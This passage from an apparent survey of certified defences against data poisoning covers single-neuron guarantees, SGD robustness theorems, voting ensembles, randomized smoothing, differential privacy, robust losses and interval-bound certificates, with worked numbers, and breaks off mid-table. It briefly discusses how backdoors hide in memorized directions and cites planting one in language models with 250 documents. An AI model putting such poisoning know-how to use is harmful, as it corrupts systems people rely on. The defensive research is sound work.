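and the length of the right-hand side is at most 2√OPT. Two ReLU units whose weights are a distance D apart have an average squared difference of at most D²/2, which here is 2 × OPT. Adding the root-mean-square errors gives a total loss of at most (1 + √2)² × OPT, or about 5.8 × OPT.

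The same calculation applies to the earlier example of a ReLU unit with ten inputs and an attack probability of 0.1. The true weights have a loss of at most 0.1θ², so the learned weights are within 2√0.1 × θ, or about 0.63θ, of them. Neuro-Tron's theorem gives a bound of 2.1θ with 90% probability. The 0.63θ bound doesn't grow with the number of inputs, but it assumes unlimited data.

Getting arbitrarily close to OPT is probably intractable, given the hardness results for a single ReLU. But Diakonikolas and colleagues reach (1 + η) × OPT for any fixed η > 0 by returning something other than a ReLU. They use their first estimate w to split the inputs into three regions, then fit a linear function where w·x is large, predict zero where it is very negative, and fit a polynomial in between. This takes an enormous number of examples: for ten-dimensional inputs and η = 0.5, the main factor in their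 formula is 80⁸, or more than 10¹⁵, ignoring constants.

Later work kept the constant factor and relaxed the assumptions. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, proved a constant-factor guarantee for a broad family of activations, including ReLU, under much milder conditions on the inputs. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) also allows the input distribution to change at test time. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) divides the data into K groups and protects against shifts in how much each group counts. Its algorithm finds weights whose squared distance from the best ones is at most a constant times a group version of OPT, plus ε. The constant doesn't depend on K or the input dimension d, and the algorithm needs on the order of Kd/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic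 factors. All three papers allow adversarial labels but train only a single neuron.

### Ordinary SGD at any width

In *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) moved to a two-layer network with any number m of hidden units. The units are leaky ReLUs with slope α on negative inputs. Each output weight is set at random to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. The hidden weights can start at any values, and SGD trains them on a standard classification loss, using a constant step size η and one fresh example per step. Here OPT is the error of the best linear classifier on the corrupted distribution.

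The proof follows the network's progress towards that classifier. Let v be its weights, scaled to length 1. Units with positive output weights should move in the direction v, and units with negative ones in the direction −v. Let H be the alignment of all the hidden weights with these target directions. One SGD step on an example (x, y) changes H by

η × g × (average slope of the units) × y(v·x),

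where g is between 0 and 1 and is larger the worse the network does on the example. The slope of every unit is between α and 1, so the average slope is too, whatever the width and the current weights. If v classifies the example correctly, every unit moves in its target direction. No unit can get stuck as a ReLU can. A flipped example pushes the units back, but by a limited amount.

As long as the network's error is well above the level the theorem promises, the clean examples outweigh the flipped ones and H grows in proportion to the number of steps T. The length of the full list of hidden weights grows more slowly, at a rate of √T, because its square rises by at most 3η per step on average. H can never exceed that length. Both can hold only for a limited number of steps, so the network must reach a low error before then. (The classic convergence proof for the perceptron works in the same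 way.)

For inputs of length at most 1 and the logistic loss, the proof gives

error ≤ (4/α) × [φ(γ) + (1 + 1/γ) × OPT],

where φ(γ) is the share of inputs within a distance γ of the best classifier's boundary. The bound holds for every γ > 0, so the best choice counts. If no input lies within 0.2 of the boundary, then φ(0.2) = 0 and the bound is 24 × OPT/α.

| OPT | Error bound for α = 0.5 | Error bound for α = 0.1 |
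|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.48% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 48% | above 100% |

The guarantee is therefore informative only when the adversary flips few labels, and it needs a lot of data. For OPT = 0.01%, a step size of 1 and hidden weights that start at zero, the limit derived from H and the length of the weights guarantees only that the network reaches the bound within about 210 million steps.

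Without a gap around the boundary, the adversary can do more harm, because φ(γ) is positive for every γ. For Gaussian inputs and similar distributions, Frei and colleagues prove a bound of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. With standard Gaussian inputs, α = 0.5 and OPT = 0.01%, the bound is about 29%. They note that a specialized algorithm for linear classifiers achieves a constant multiple of OPT on such inputs, so a defender who needs only a linear rule would do better with that algorithm than with this network.

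The theorem guarantees that some network reached during training, not necessarily the last, meets the bound on average over the examples drawn. A learner can choose among these networks with a validation set. The validation labels can come from the same corrupted distribution, since the theorem bounds error on that distribution.

### A network that learns a straight line

In their experiments, Frei and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on two clusters of points centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). They removed points whose first coordinate was within 0.5 of zero, flipped all labels in a band on either side of the gap, and flipped 10% of the labels outside the band at random. With the band set so that OPT = 25%, the network learned a boundary nearly identical to the best linear one. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the best linear classifier until OPT passed 30%.

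This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. A network without constant terms gives x and 2x the same label, so it can't reproduce a flipped band exactly, however long it trains. When Frei and colleagues added trainable constants, trained the output weights too and chose a suitable initialization, the network learned a curved boundary and came close to the best possible accuracy on the corrupted labels. That is an improvement if the band was a real feature of the data, but if an adversary put it there, the more capable network has learned to reproduce the adversary's labels.

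### The challenge and the 2021 theorem

Frei and colleagues' theorem, which appeared in January 2021, meets all three conditions Karmakar and colleagues set in 2020: it holds at any width, it applies to ordinary SGD, and it doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. So by 2023, researchers had already shown that a finite network can train robustly.

Karmakar and colleagues' narrower claim, about regression, is also hard to accept if one ReLU unit counts as a nonlinear function, because both 2020 papers on single units study regression with adversarial labels. Those papers discuss agnostic learning and OPT rather than data poisoning, which may be why the two lines of work remained so separate.

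But the 2021 theorem is much narrower than its title might suggest. It applies to classification when the adversary changes only labels, and it bounds the network's error relative to that of the best linear classifier. If that classifier has an error of 20% on clean data, the bound exceeds 100% even without an attack. Adding units does not weaken the guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover anything those units could learn beyond a linear classifier.

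### Fitting flipped labels without much harm

SGD in the 2021 theorem uses each example once, so the network never has to memorize a flipped label. In practice, networks often train on the same data until they fit every label. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that this can be harmless, again for a two-layer network of any width. The proof assumes a smoothed leaky ReLU and full-batch gradient descent.

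The clean data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, one for each label, in p dimensions. An adversary flips labels with an average probability η below some small constant. With high probability, the trained network classifies all n training examples as labelled, including the flipped ones. Its error on new examples with equally corrupted labels is at most

η + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)),

where C is a constant. The η is unavoidable in such a test, since a perfect classifier also disagrees with the flipped labels. On clean labels, the error is at most the exponential term.

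A simple linear model shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the learner sums the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the shared cluster centres contribute a signal of about n‖μ‖² toward the correct label, slightly less if a few training labels are wrong. The random parts of the inputs contribute noise of about √(np). The squared ratio of signal to noise is n‖μ‖⁴/p.

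In high dimensions, the random parts of different inputs are almost at right angles, so the network can fit a wrong label using a direction specific to that example and hardly change its output on new inputs. Frei and colleagues also show that the losses on all training examples fall at roughly the same rate, so the examples with flipped labels never dominate training.

The theorem requires the number of features p to be at least of order n²·log(n/δ) for a failure probability of order δ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 11.5 million features, ignoring constants. A dataset of 60,000 images would need more than 3.6 billion features per image, whereas MNIST images have 784. The theorem is therefore best read as proof that such harmless memorization is possible in a nonlinear network, but it doesn't explain memorization on ordinary image datasets.

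It also fits Manoj and Blum's account of backdoors. The network stores each wrong label in a direction along which clean data have very little component, and an attacker who can add that direction to a test input may be able to trigger the wrong answer.

### Deep networks and noisy gradients

The closest result for deep networks does not use SGD. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D with weights in a bounded range, and draw one uniformly at random from all those that fit the training labels to within a small tolerance τ. Nobody can carry out this procedure at a realistic size, but it is meant to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's.

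They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. A great many settings of the large network's weights then represent nearly the same function. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs fits n clean random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which for t = 1% and n = 1,000,000 is about e^(−10,050). With enough data, the accurate settings vastly outnumber the inaccurate ones that still fit the examples.

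Their adversary sees all the inputs, chooses any m labels and changes each by a bounded amount. The random network must fit these labels too. Apart from constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs on which it is off by more than τ is at most

W(wD + m)d/n.

For W = 100, D = 10, w = 5, d = 2 and a million examples, the bound is 1% with no corruption and 3% with 100 corrupted labels. With 5,000 corrupted labels, half a percent of the data, it exceeds 100%. The proof adds a component to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example and does not change the function elsewhere. This shows that the damage can stay local, which could not be shown by counting training errors. The random network itself needn't contain any such component.

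Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, analyse Langevin Monte Carlo, an algorithm that can be run in practice. It adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, which lets training escape bad stationary points. The theorem covers two-layer networks of any width with smooth, bounded units such as tanh, and requires a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on the hidden weights W. With enough data and steps and a low enough noise level, the expected penalized loss gets arbitrarily close to its minimum.

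Kumar and colleagues assume only that the labels are bounded in size by B, and they model no adversary. If the data is poisoned, their theorem guarantees a low loss on the poisoned distribution, but the penalty also allows a guarantee for clean data. For tanh units and squared error, λ must exceed 2R²‖a‖², where R is the largest input length and a is the list of output weights. Zero weights have a loss of at most B²/2, so the best weights satisfy ‖W‖² ≤ B²/λ, and the network's output never exceeds B/√2. The loss on any single example is therefore at most about 1.46B². If an adversary replaces a share ρ of the distribution with other examples within the same limits, the weights that minimize the poisoned loss have an excess penalized loss of at most 2.9ρB² on clean data, or 0.029B² for ρ = 1%. This bound holds at any width and covers changed inputs as well as changed labels.

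The same calculation shows that the penalty prevents the best network from outputting more than 71% of the largest label. Smaller output weights lower the threshold for λ but leave this limit unchanged. Kumar and colleagues tested widths from 16 to 1,024 on the function 2sin(πx), with λ just above the threshold, and report training losses of 1.50 to 1.56. If these are mean squared errors over evenly spread inputs, predicting zero everywhere would give a loss of 2. They argue that the penalty doesn't dominate training, because added label noise still changes the final loss, but a network this constrained has learned only a small part of the function.

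The running time is also uncertain. It grows with the Poincaré constant, which measures how hard it is for the noisy process to move between regions of low loss. General upper bounds on this constant are exponential in the number of weights, and Kumar and colleagues leave a better bound for their networks as an open problem.

Work on deep regression under random noise has gone further in some respects, but its guarantees don't cover poisoning. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) allows label noise with occasional very large values for ReLU networks, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does the same for smooth networks. Their theorems concern the network that minimizes a robust loss and don't establish whether SGD would find it.

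## Guarantees from voting, added noise and robust losses, 2019 to 2026

A learner can get a robustness guarantee for deep networks by running ordinary training inside a procedure that limits the influence of any one example. The proof then only has to cover that procedure, not SGD. This approach usually lowers accuracy, requires more computation, or both.

### One vote per part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate network on each part and lets the networks vote on every test input. A hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. The assignment must depend only on the example itself, because if the parts were filled in order, an adversary could alter every part by inserting one example at the front.

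Training must also be repeatable, or votes could change for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. They otherwise train with standard SGD, and the proof requires no assumptions about the network or its loss.

Inserting or removing one example changes one part, so at most one network changes its vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the gap by two. If the winner c has n_c votes, its win survives any number of insertions and removals up to

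(n_c − n_c′ − t)/2, rounded down,

for whichever rival c′ makes this number smallest. Ties go to the class with the lower index, so t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph, with 30 votes for cat, 14 for dog and 6 for other classes. Cat wins ties because it has the lower index. Eight changes to the training set could make the vote 22 to 22, which cat still wins, but a ninth could make it 21 to 23, so the certificate is 8. If dog had the 30 votes and cat the 14, eight changes could produce a tie that cat wins, so the certificate would be 7. Even a unanimous vote among 50 networks gives a certificate of at most 25. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part, so a certificate of 8 covers four replacements.

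The theorem works in both directions, so a defender who has only the poisoned data can compute the certificate from it. A certificate of 8 means that training on the clean data would have given the same answer, if the two datasets differ by at most eight insertions and removals. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, this also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't have fooled an ensemble trained on the clean data.

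Levine and Feizi report the median certificate, the attack size at which half the test images are both correctly classified and certified. The training times below are for a single graphics processor, though the parts can train in parallel.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 95.9% | 448 | about 6.6 hours |
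| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93.4% | 509 | about 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70.2% | 9 | about 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 55.7% | 5 | about 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 44.5% | none | about 5 hours |

The method takes little compute, but it loses a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, each network trains on only 1,000 images, and the vote is right 70% of the time, whereas ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 images exceed 90%. The median certificate is 9 examples, or 0.018% of the training set, compared with 0.75% for MNIST with 1,200 parts. Using more parts raises the highest possible certificate but makes the individual networks less accurate. With 250 parts, fewer test images have a certificate of at least 9, but about 14% have one of at least 50, which is more than an ensemble of 50 can certify.

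The trade-off is much better if the adversary can change only labels. The inputs can then be trusted, so every network can use features learned from all of them without labels. Each network needs only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reaches 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 label flips. Levine and Feizi also test the extreme case of one label per part, on the task of telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. They sort the 13,007 images into two clusters without using labels, and each label then counts as one vote on which cluster is which digit. This classifier is 95.5% accurate and withstands 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of all the labels.

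### Better use of the votes

The vote-gap proof must assume that every poisoned example reaches a network that currently votes for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) weakens this assumption by letting the networks' training sets overlap. The method cuts the data into kd small pieces and trains kd networks on d pieces each. Each network still sees 1/k of the data and each example still reaches 1/k of the networks, but the networks that an example reaches may disagree.

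With k = 50 and d = 16, for example, each example reaches 16 of the 800 networks. Suppose 10 of those 16 vote for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for something else. An adversary who turns all 16 towards dog reduces cat's lead over dog by 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 votes out of 800, or 2.75%. In the original scheme, one example could reduce the lead by 2 votes out of 50, or 4%. The certificate adds up the largest of these reductions, since the adversary will choose the most damaging pieces.

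Other researchers use random subsets. They must estimate the vote shares by sampling, so their certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that, with an error rate of 0.1%, such methods certify fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned examples, while the original deterministic vote certifies over 46%.

A plain vote also ignores how the networks that voted for losing classes score the top two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every network votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. Suppose cat has 20 votes, dog has 16, and the other 14 are split among other classes, with at most 2 for each. The plain certificate is 2. If 11 of those 14 networks score cat above dog, cat wins the second round by 31 to 19, and six changes can at most produce a tie. The adversary could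 also eliminate cat in the first round, which takes at least nine changes, or replace dog with another opponent, which takes at least seven. The certificate is therefore 6.

The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly and certifies, all with k = 50.

| Method | Training cost | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
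| Plain vote | 1 | 58.1 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 19.4 |
| Overlapping parts, d = 32 | 32 | 61.3 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Overlapping parts with run-off | 32 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 | 22.0 |
| 32 averaged networks per part, with run-off | 32 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 47.6 |

The last row uses an anonymous referee's idea of training 32 networks on each part with different random seeds and averaging their scores before the vote. Most of its advantage must come from the averaging, because adding the run-off to averaged networks improved the CIFAR-10 results by at most 3.7 points. The run-off needs no extra training, though, and its only drawback is slightly lower accuracy on clean data. With 250 parts, training took about 3 hours for a plain vote plus run-off and 47.3 hours for overlapping parts with d = 16.

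### Counting the flips inside each part

All these certificates assume that one poisoned example can make a network vote for any class, though changing the vote of a network trained on thousands of images may be much harder. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, first calculate how many label flips it takes to switch each network's vote to each class, then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result.

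If ten networks vote 7 to 3 and the leading class wins ties, the adversary has to switch three of them. The older certificate therefore tolerates two flips. But if switching any of the seven takes at least 40 flips in its own part, the attack needs at least 120, and the certificate is 119. When the number of flips needed differs from network to network, choosing which networks to switch is a version of the knapsack problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve it for each class in time that grows with the square of the number of parts.

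On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median certificate up to 26.5% higher than the older method achieved with 1,000 parts, which weakens the usual reason for splitting data so finely. But the results cover only label flips, and the exact count for each network relies on the equivalence between infinitely wide networks and kernel methods. For networks of finite width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues must use the looser bounds for ordinary training that Sosnin and colleagues developed.

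### Noise in the training data

Randomised smoothing limits the influence of individual examples by training a model on each of many noisy copies of the training set and returning the most common prediction. If the noise is large compared with the attack, noisy copies of the clean and poisoned data are hard to tell apart, so models trained on either must make each prediction about equally often.

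Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to label flips in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Suppose there are two classes, the learner randomly flips each training label with probability 0.4, and 90% of the resulting models classify a test input correctly. An adversary who flips one label before this noise is added changes the probability of any particular set of noisy labels by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With r flips, the share of wrong answers can rise to at most 10% × 1.5ʳ. This bound is 34% for three flips and 51% for four, so three flips can't change the majority.

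This calculation assumes the worst factor for every noisy copy at once, which is impossible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, gives the exact worst case. In this example, it raises the certificate from three flips to ten.

Training on labels that are 40% wrong lowers accuracy, and training thousands of networks takes a lot of computing. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training thousands of networks by using linear classifiers, whose average result they can calculate directly, on features that a network has learned without labels. According to Levine and Feizi, the method's accuracy on MNIST is below 60%, and it can't certify most test images against even 200 label flips. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips it certifies against is 175, less than half the label-only voting method's median.

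Maurice Weber and colleagues' *RAB* (2020) adds Gaussian noise to the training inputs. Its guarantee limits the combined Euclidean length of all changes to the training set. With two classes, noise of standard deviation σ and a 90% vote, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a limit of about 1.28σ, regardless of the number of images. Levine and Feizi note that the largest certificate reported for the images of 1s and 7s was a length of 2 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this covers changing one pixel by about 0.018 in every image, or completely changing four pixels in the entire dataset.

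*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random subsets with noise. It separately limits how many training examples the adversary can alter, how far it can move each input, how much it can change each label, and how far it can move the test input, which allows for a backdoor trigger. The adversary can't add or remove examples. The learner repeatedly draws a random subset, adds noise to the subset and to the test input, and averages the resulting predictions.

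Working out the best statistical test for every combination of noise and attack would be laborious, so Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data is at most τ, the leading class can lose at most τ in probability and the runner-up can gain at most τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe.

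For example, suppose the adversary alters 100 of 50,000 examples, and each subset contains 50 examples drawn with replacement. About 9.5% of subsets then contain an altered example. Without noise, τ is 0.095 and the leading class must lead by 19 percentage points. Suppose instead that the learner adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, and the adversary can move each input by at most half the noise's standard deviation. Even the affected subsets are then hard to distinguish from their unaltered versions, with a total variation of about 0.20 for subsets with one altered example and 0.28 for those with two. Weighting these figures by how often such subsets occur gives τ ≈ 0.019, so a lead of about 4 points is enough.

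Rose and Oprea group subsets by the number of altered examples, which makes this calculation possible for many kinds of noise. *RAB* and earlier random-subset methods are special cases of their method. The learner still has to train many models on small, noisy samples, which makes each model weaker.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. It requires random training, and it requires that changing one example barely alters the probability of any outcome. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example,

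P(outcome on D) ≤ eᵋ × P(outcome on D′) + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. The outcome can be that the model misclassifies a certain input, so this is also a guarantee against poisoning. For networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length and adds noise to every step. It therefore changes SGD itself instead of wrapping a procedure around it.

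To extend the bound to k examples, change them one at a time. Let q₀ be the probability of a mistake after clean training and q_k the probability after k changes. The definition gives q₁ ≤ eᵋq₀ + δ, and applying it again gives q₂ ≤ e^(2ε)q₀ + (1 + eᵋ)δ. After k steps,

q_k ≤ e^(kε)q₀ + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(eᵋ − 1).

The guarantee weakens exponentially with k. Suppose clean training makes the mistake 5% of the time, ε is 1 and δ is negligible. The bound is 14% after one changed example, 37% after two and over 100% after three. With ε = 0.1, the same figures apply to 10, 20 and 30 examples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. To keep the bound below 50% for that many changed examples, ε would have to be below about 0.009, which would require much more noise and lower accuracy.

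Part of this exponential loss arises because the proof changes one example at a time and applies the worst-case bound at each step. Suppose a method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation ten times the largest possible effect of one example. It satisfies the definition with ε ≈ 0.34 and δ = 0.00001, and the chain of inequalities guarantees that a 5% chance of error stays below 50% for up to six changed examples. But k examples can shift the result by at most k times as much as one, and a direct comparison of the bell curves before and after the changes raises the limit to 16.

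According to Rose and Oprea, Ma, Zhu and Hsu used differential privacy in 2019 to certify overall accuracy, and Liu and colleagues extended this to individual predictions in 2023 with a sharper analysis of groups of examples. Saxena and colleagues (2026) linked differential privacy to the hypothesis tests behind smoothing, which makes methods with many noisy steps, such as DP-SGD, easier to analyse. All these guarantees concern probabilities over the random training, so a user who trains only one model doesn't know whether that run produced one of the bad outcomes.

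### A loss that allows for bad data

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, train a single network with a modified loss. In the simplest case, an adversary has replaced at most a share α of the examples, and the learner can't tell which ones. The modified loss therefore covers the worst case by dropping the share α that the network fits best and counting the largest possible loss in their place.

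Suppose there are 1,000 examples, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the average loss is 0.05. If α is 1% and the ten best-fitted examples have a loss of 0, the robust loss is (50 + 10)/1,000 = 0.06. The average loss on the original clean examples can't exceed this, whatever the adversary did. The bound holds for any weights, so it doesn't depend on how SGD found them.

The full version also allows for small changes to test inputs, within a set the learner chooses, and for sampling error. A parameter r sets how much sampling error it allows for. With probability at least 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)), where n is the number of examples, the expected loss on perturbed test data is no higher than the robust loss in training. A larger r makes the guarantee more likely to hold but loosens the bound.

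The O(1) term in this probability may be very large. The guarantee covers all weights at once, whatever the size of the network, so it must hold even for a network that fits every training image and its immediate surroundings but is wrong everywhere else. If α and r are small, such a network has a low robust loss but a high test loss. The guarantee can rule it out only if the surroundings of the training images cover most of the distribution, which would take an enormous number of images. So for ordinary image datasets, the formula alone probably guarantees little. However, Bennouna and colleagues report that in their experiments the robust training loss exceeded the test loss with high probability, which wasn't true of the earlier methods they tested.

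They also report that training takes hardly any longer than adversarial training, a standard defence against test-time attacks. Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because it searches for the worst change to each input at every step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method outperformed Levine and Feizi's voting method under the attacks they tried, though this compares measured performance, not certificates. The learner can set the budget, a fraction α, to any value, but the bound on the loss always includes about α times the largest possible loss. Like other bounds on average loss, it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

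### Unchanged predictions can still be wrong

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that stability is the wrong thing to certify. A classifier that always answers "negative" would get a perfect stability certificate, because no poisoning can change its answer. The percentages reported for voting methods count only correctly classified test images. But someone who uses the ensemble on a new image doesn't know the correct label, and a certificate of 8 is not evidence that the answer is right.

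Balcan and colleagues propose a learner that returns a label y for a test input, together with a number η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to a known class and the adversary has corrupted at most a share η of the training data. To compute η, the learner finds the smallest training error of any rule in the class that gives the test input the opposite label. If that error is 8%, y is guaranteed to be correct for any corruption below 8%. If y were wrong, the true rule would disagree with at least 8% of the training examples, so the adversary would have had to corrupt at least that many.

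For example, suppose the inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels those above 0.5 positive. Any threshold rule that labels 0.6 negative is wrong on about 100 clean examples. An adversary who corrupts 3% of the data can make about 30 of these examples agree with the false rule, but about 70 errors remain. The learner can therefore guarantee the correct answer at 0.6 against 3% corruption. The same adversary can prevent such a guarantee for inputs within 0.06 of the threshold. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give valid guarantees at more points than theirs does.

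This answers the objection well, but it doesn't yet help with deep networks. The learner has to find the rule with the fewest errors, which can be intractable for networks. A network with enough spare capacity can also fit nearly all the training data while giving the test input either label, and then η is close to zero everywhere. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear classifiers with well-behaved inputs. They also extend the definition to data that no rule in the class fits perfectly, but the guarantee is then weaker, because the learner may be wrong where every low-error rule is wrong.

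### How much poison any learner can tolerate

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a test input accurately, then with N training examples any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned examples. They assume the adversary knows the clean distribution and can insert and remove examples.

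Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, each with its own arbitrary label. A learner can find out an input's label only by seeing a labeled example of that input, which takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. A training set of 50,000 examples contains each input about 50,000/1,000 = 50 times, so an adversary can hide one input's label by changing at most about 50 examples.

The general argument resembles the one Kearns and Li used for malicious errors. If two possible distributions have different correct answers on the test input, and the total variation distance between them is Δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell them apart. An adversary can make N examples from one look like N examples from the other by changing ΔN of them on average. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for three kinds of problem, including the one above and classes that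 follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread. The general claim remains unproved, and it omits constant factors that matter a great deal in practice.

If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence. When accurate training needs at least n examples, a defender can divide N examples into N/n parts, and the vote then tolerates a fixed fraction of N/n changes. Better defences would need learners that require less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the networks in the vote more varied, automatically altered copies of their training images. At similar certified accuracy, the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a dataset of traffic signs. Training ran for 600 to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200.

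The conjecture would also explain the 5,952 flips in the experiment with 1s and 7s, where each voter needed only one label. It implies that a good defence can tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, unlike the ordinary training that Souly and colleagues tested.

One objection to the conjecture concerns attackers who want to lower overall accuracy instead of changing one prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that different test inputs may need different poisoned examples, and one set may not be able to affect all of them. In that case, the conjecture overestimates what such an attacker can do. The certified percentages for voting also overestimate it, because they let the adversary use its whole budget again on every test image. Wang and colleagues measured the difference for a single insertion or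 removal on CIFAR-10, using a plain vote among 50 networks. When each test image was considered separately, 67.85% were correctly classified and certified, while the worst single change would have left 68.79% of all test images correctly classified.

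## Certificates computed for ordinary training, 2024 to 2026

Voting, smoothing and differential privacy change how the learner trains or predicts. Since 2024, several groups have instead computed certificates for a given training run, with its own network, starting weights and order of examples. They look for a region that contains every set of weights the run could end with under any permitted attack. If every set of weights in the region gives the same prediction on a test input, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

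The certificate is useful only if this region is small, and most of the work goes into keeping it small.

### An interval for every weight

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. Both limits start at the weight's initial value, and AGT updates them with each batch:

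1. Bound the gradient of each example over all weights within the current limits. Do this once for the clean example and once for the example altered as much as the adversary may alter it.
2. Find the largest and smallest average gradient the adversary could produce by corrupting any n examples in the batch.
3. Compute the new lower limit as the old lower limit minus η times the largest average gradient, and the new upper limit as the old upper limit minus η times the smallest.

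For a network, the first step uses interval arithmetic. Multiplying a weight between −0.1 and 0.3 by an input between 1 and 2 gives a result between −0.2 and 0.6. A ReLU unit that receives this result outputs a value between 0 and 0.6, and its slope could be 0 or 1. AGT carries such ranges forward through the network to the loss, then backward to the gradients. It can also use CROWN, a method that bounds each unit's output with sloping lines instead of constants. CROWN tends to give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic for deep networks and looser ones for shallow, wide networks, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

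The second step depends on what the adversary can do. If the adversary can change examples by limited amounts, AGT computes how much further each gradient could move and adds the n largest of these amounts to the clean total. If the adversary can only delete examples, the largest average comes from deleting the n smallest gradients.

An adversary who can insert arbitrary examples could make the gradients arbitrarily large and the intervals infinite, so the learner must clip every gradient entry to between −κ and κ. Against this adversary, the certificate therefore covers only clipped SGD, although Sosnin and colleagues say their framework leaves the learning algorithm unmodified.

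AGT also overestimates the adversary's power. It repeats the second step separately for each weight, so its bounds may allow the adversary to corrupt one set of examples to move the first weight and a different set to move the second. It also has to allow n new corruptions in every batch, even when the certificate covers only n corruptions in the whole dataset, because all n might fall in the same batch.

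An adversary who doesn't know the order of the examples can't concentrate the attack in this way. Suppose 600 of 60,000 examples are corrupted and the learner shuffles all 60,000 into ten batches of 6,000. The average batch contains 60 corrupted examples, and the chance that any batch contains more than 90 is below one in a thousand. AGT could then use n = 90 instead of 600, but the guarantee would have a small chance of failing.

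### Two steps by hand

As an example, a model predicts wx and trains on inputs of 1, 1, 2 and 2 with labels of 2, 2, 4 and 4. The weight w = 2 fits the data perfectly. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.1 and uses all four examples at each step. The adversary may change one label by at most 1.

The gradient of the squared error on one example is 2(wx − y)x. Changing a label by 1 moves this gradient by 2 if x = 1 and by 4 if x = 2, so the worst attack changes a label at x = 2 and moves the average gradient by 1.

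| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the step | 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Clean gradient at x = 1 | −4 | −2.2 to −1.8 |
| Clean gradient at x = 2 | −16 | −8.8 to −7.2 |
| Average clean gradient | −10 | −5.5 to −4.5 |
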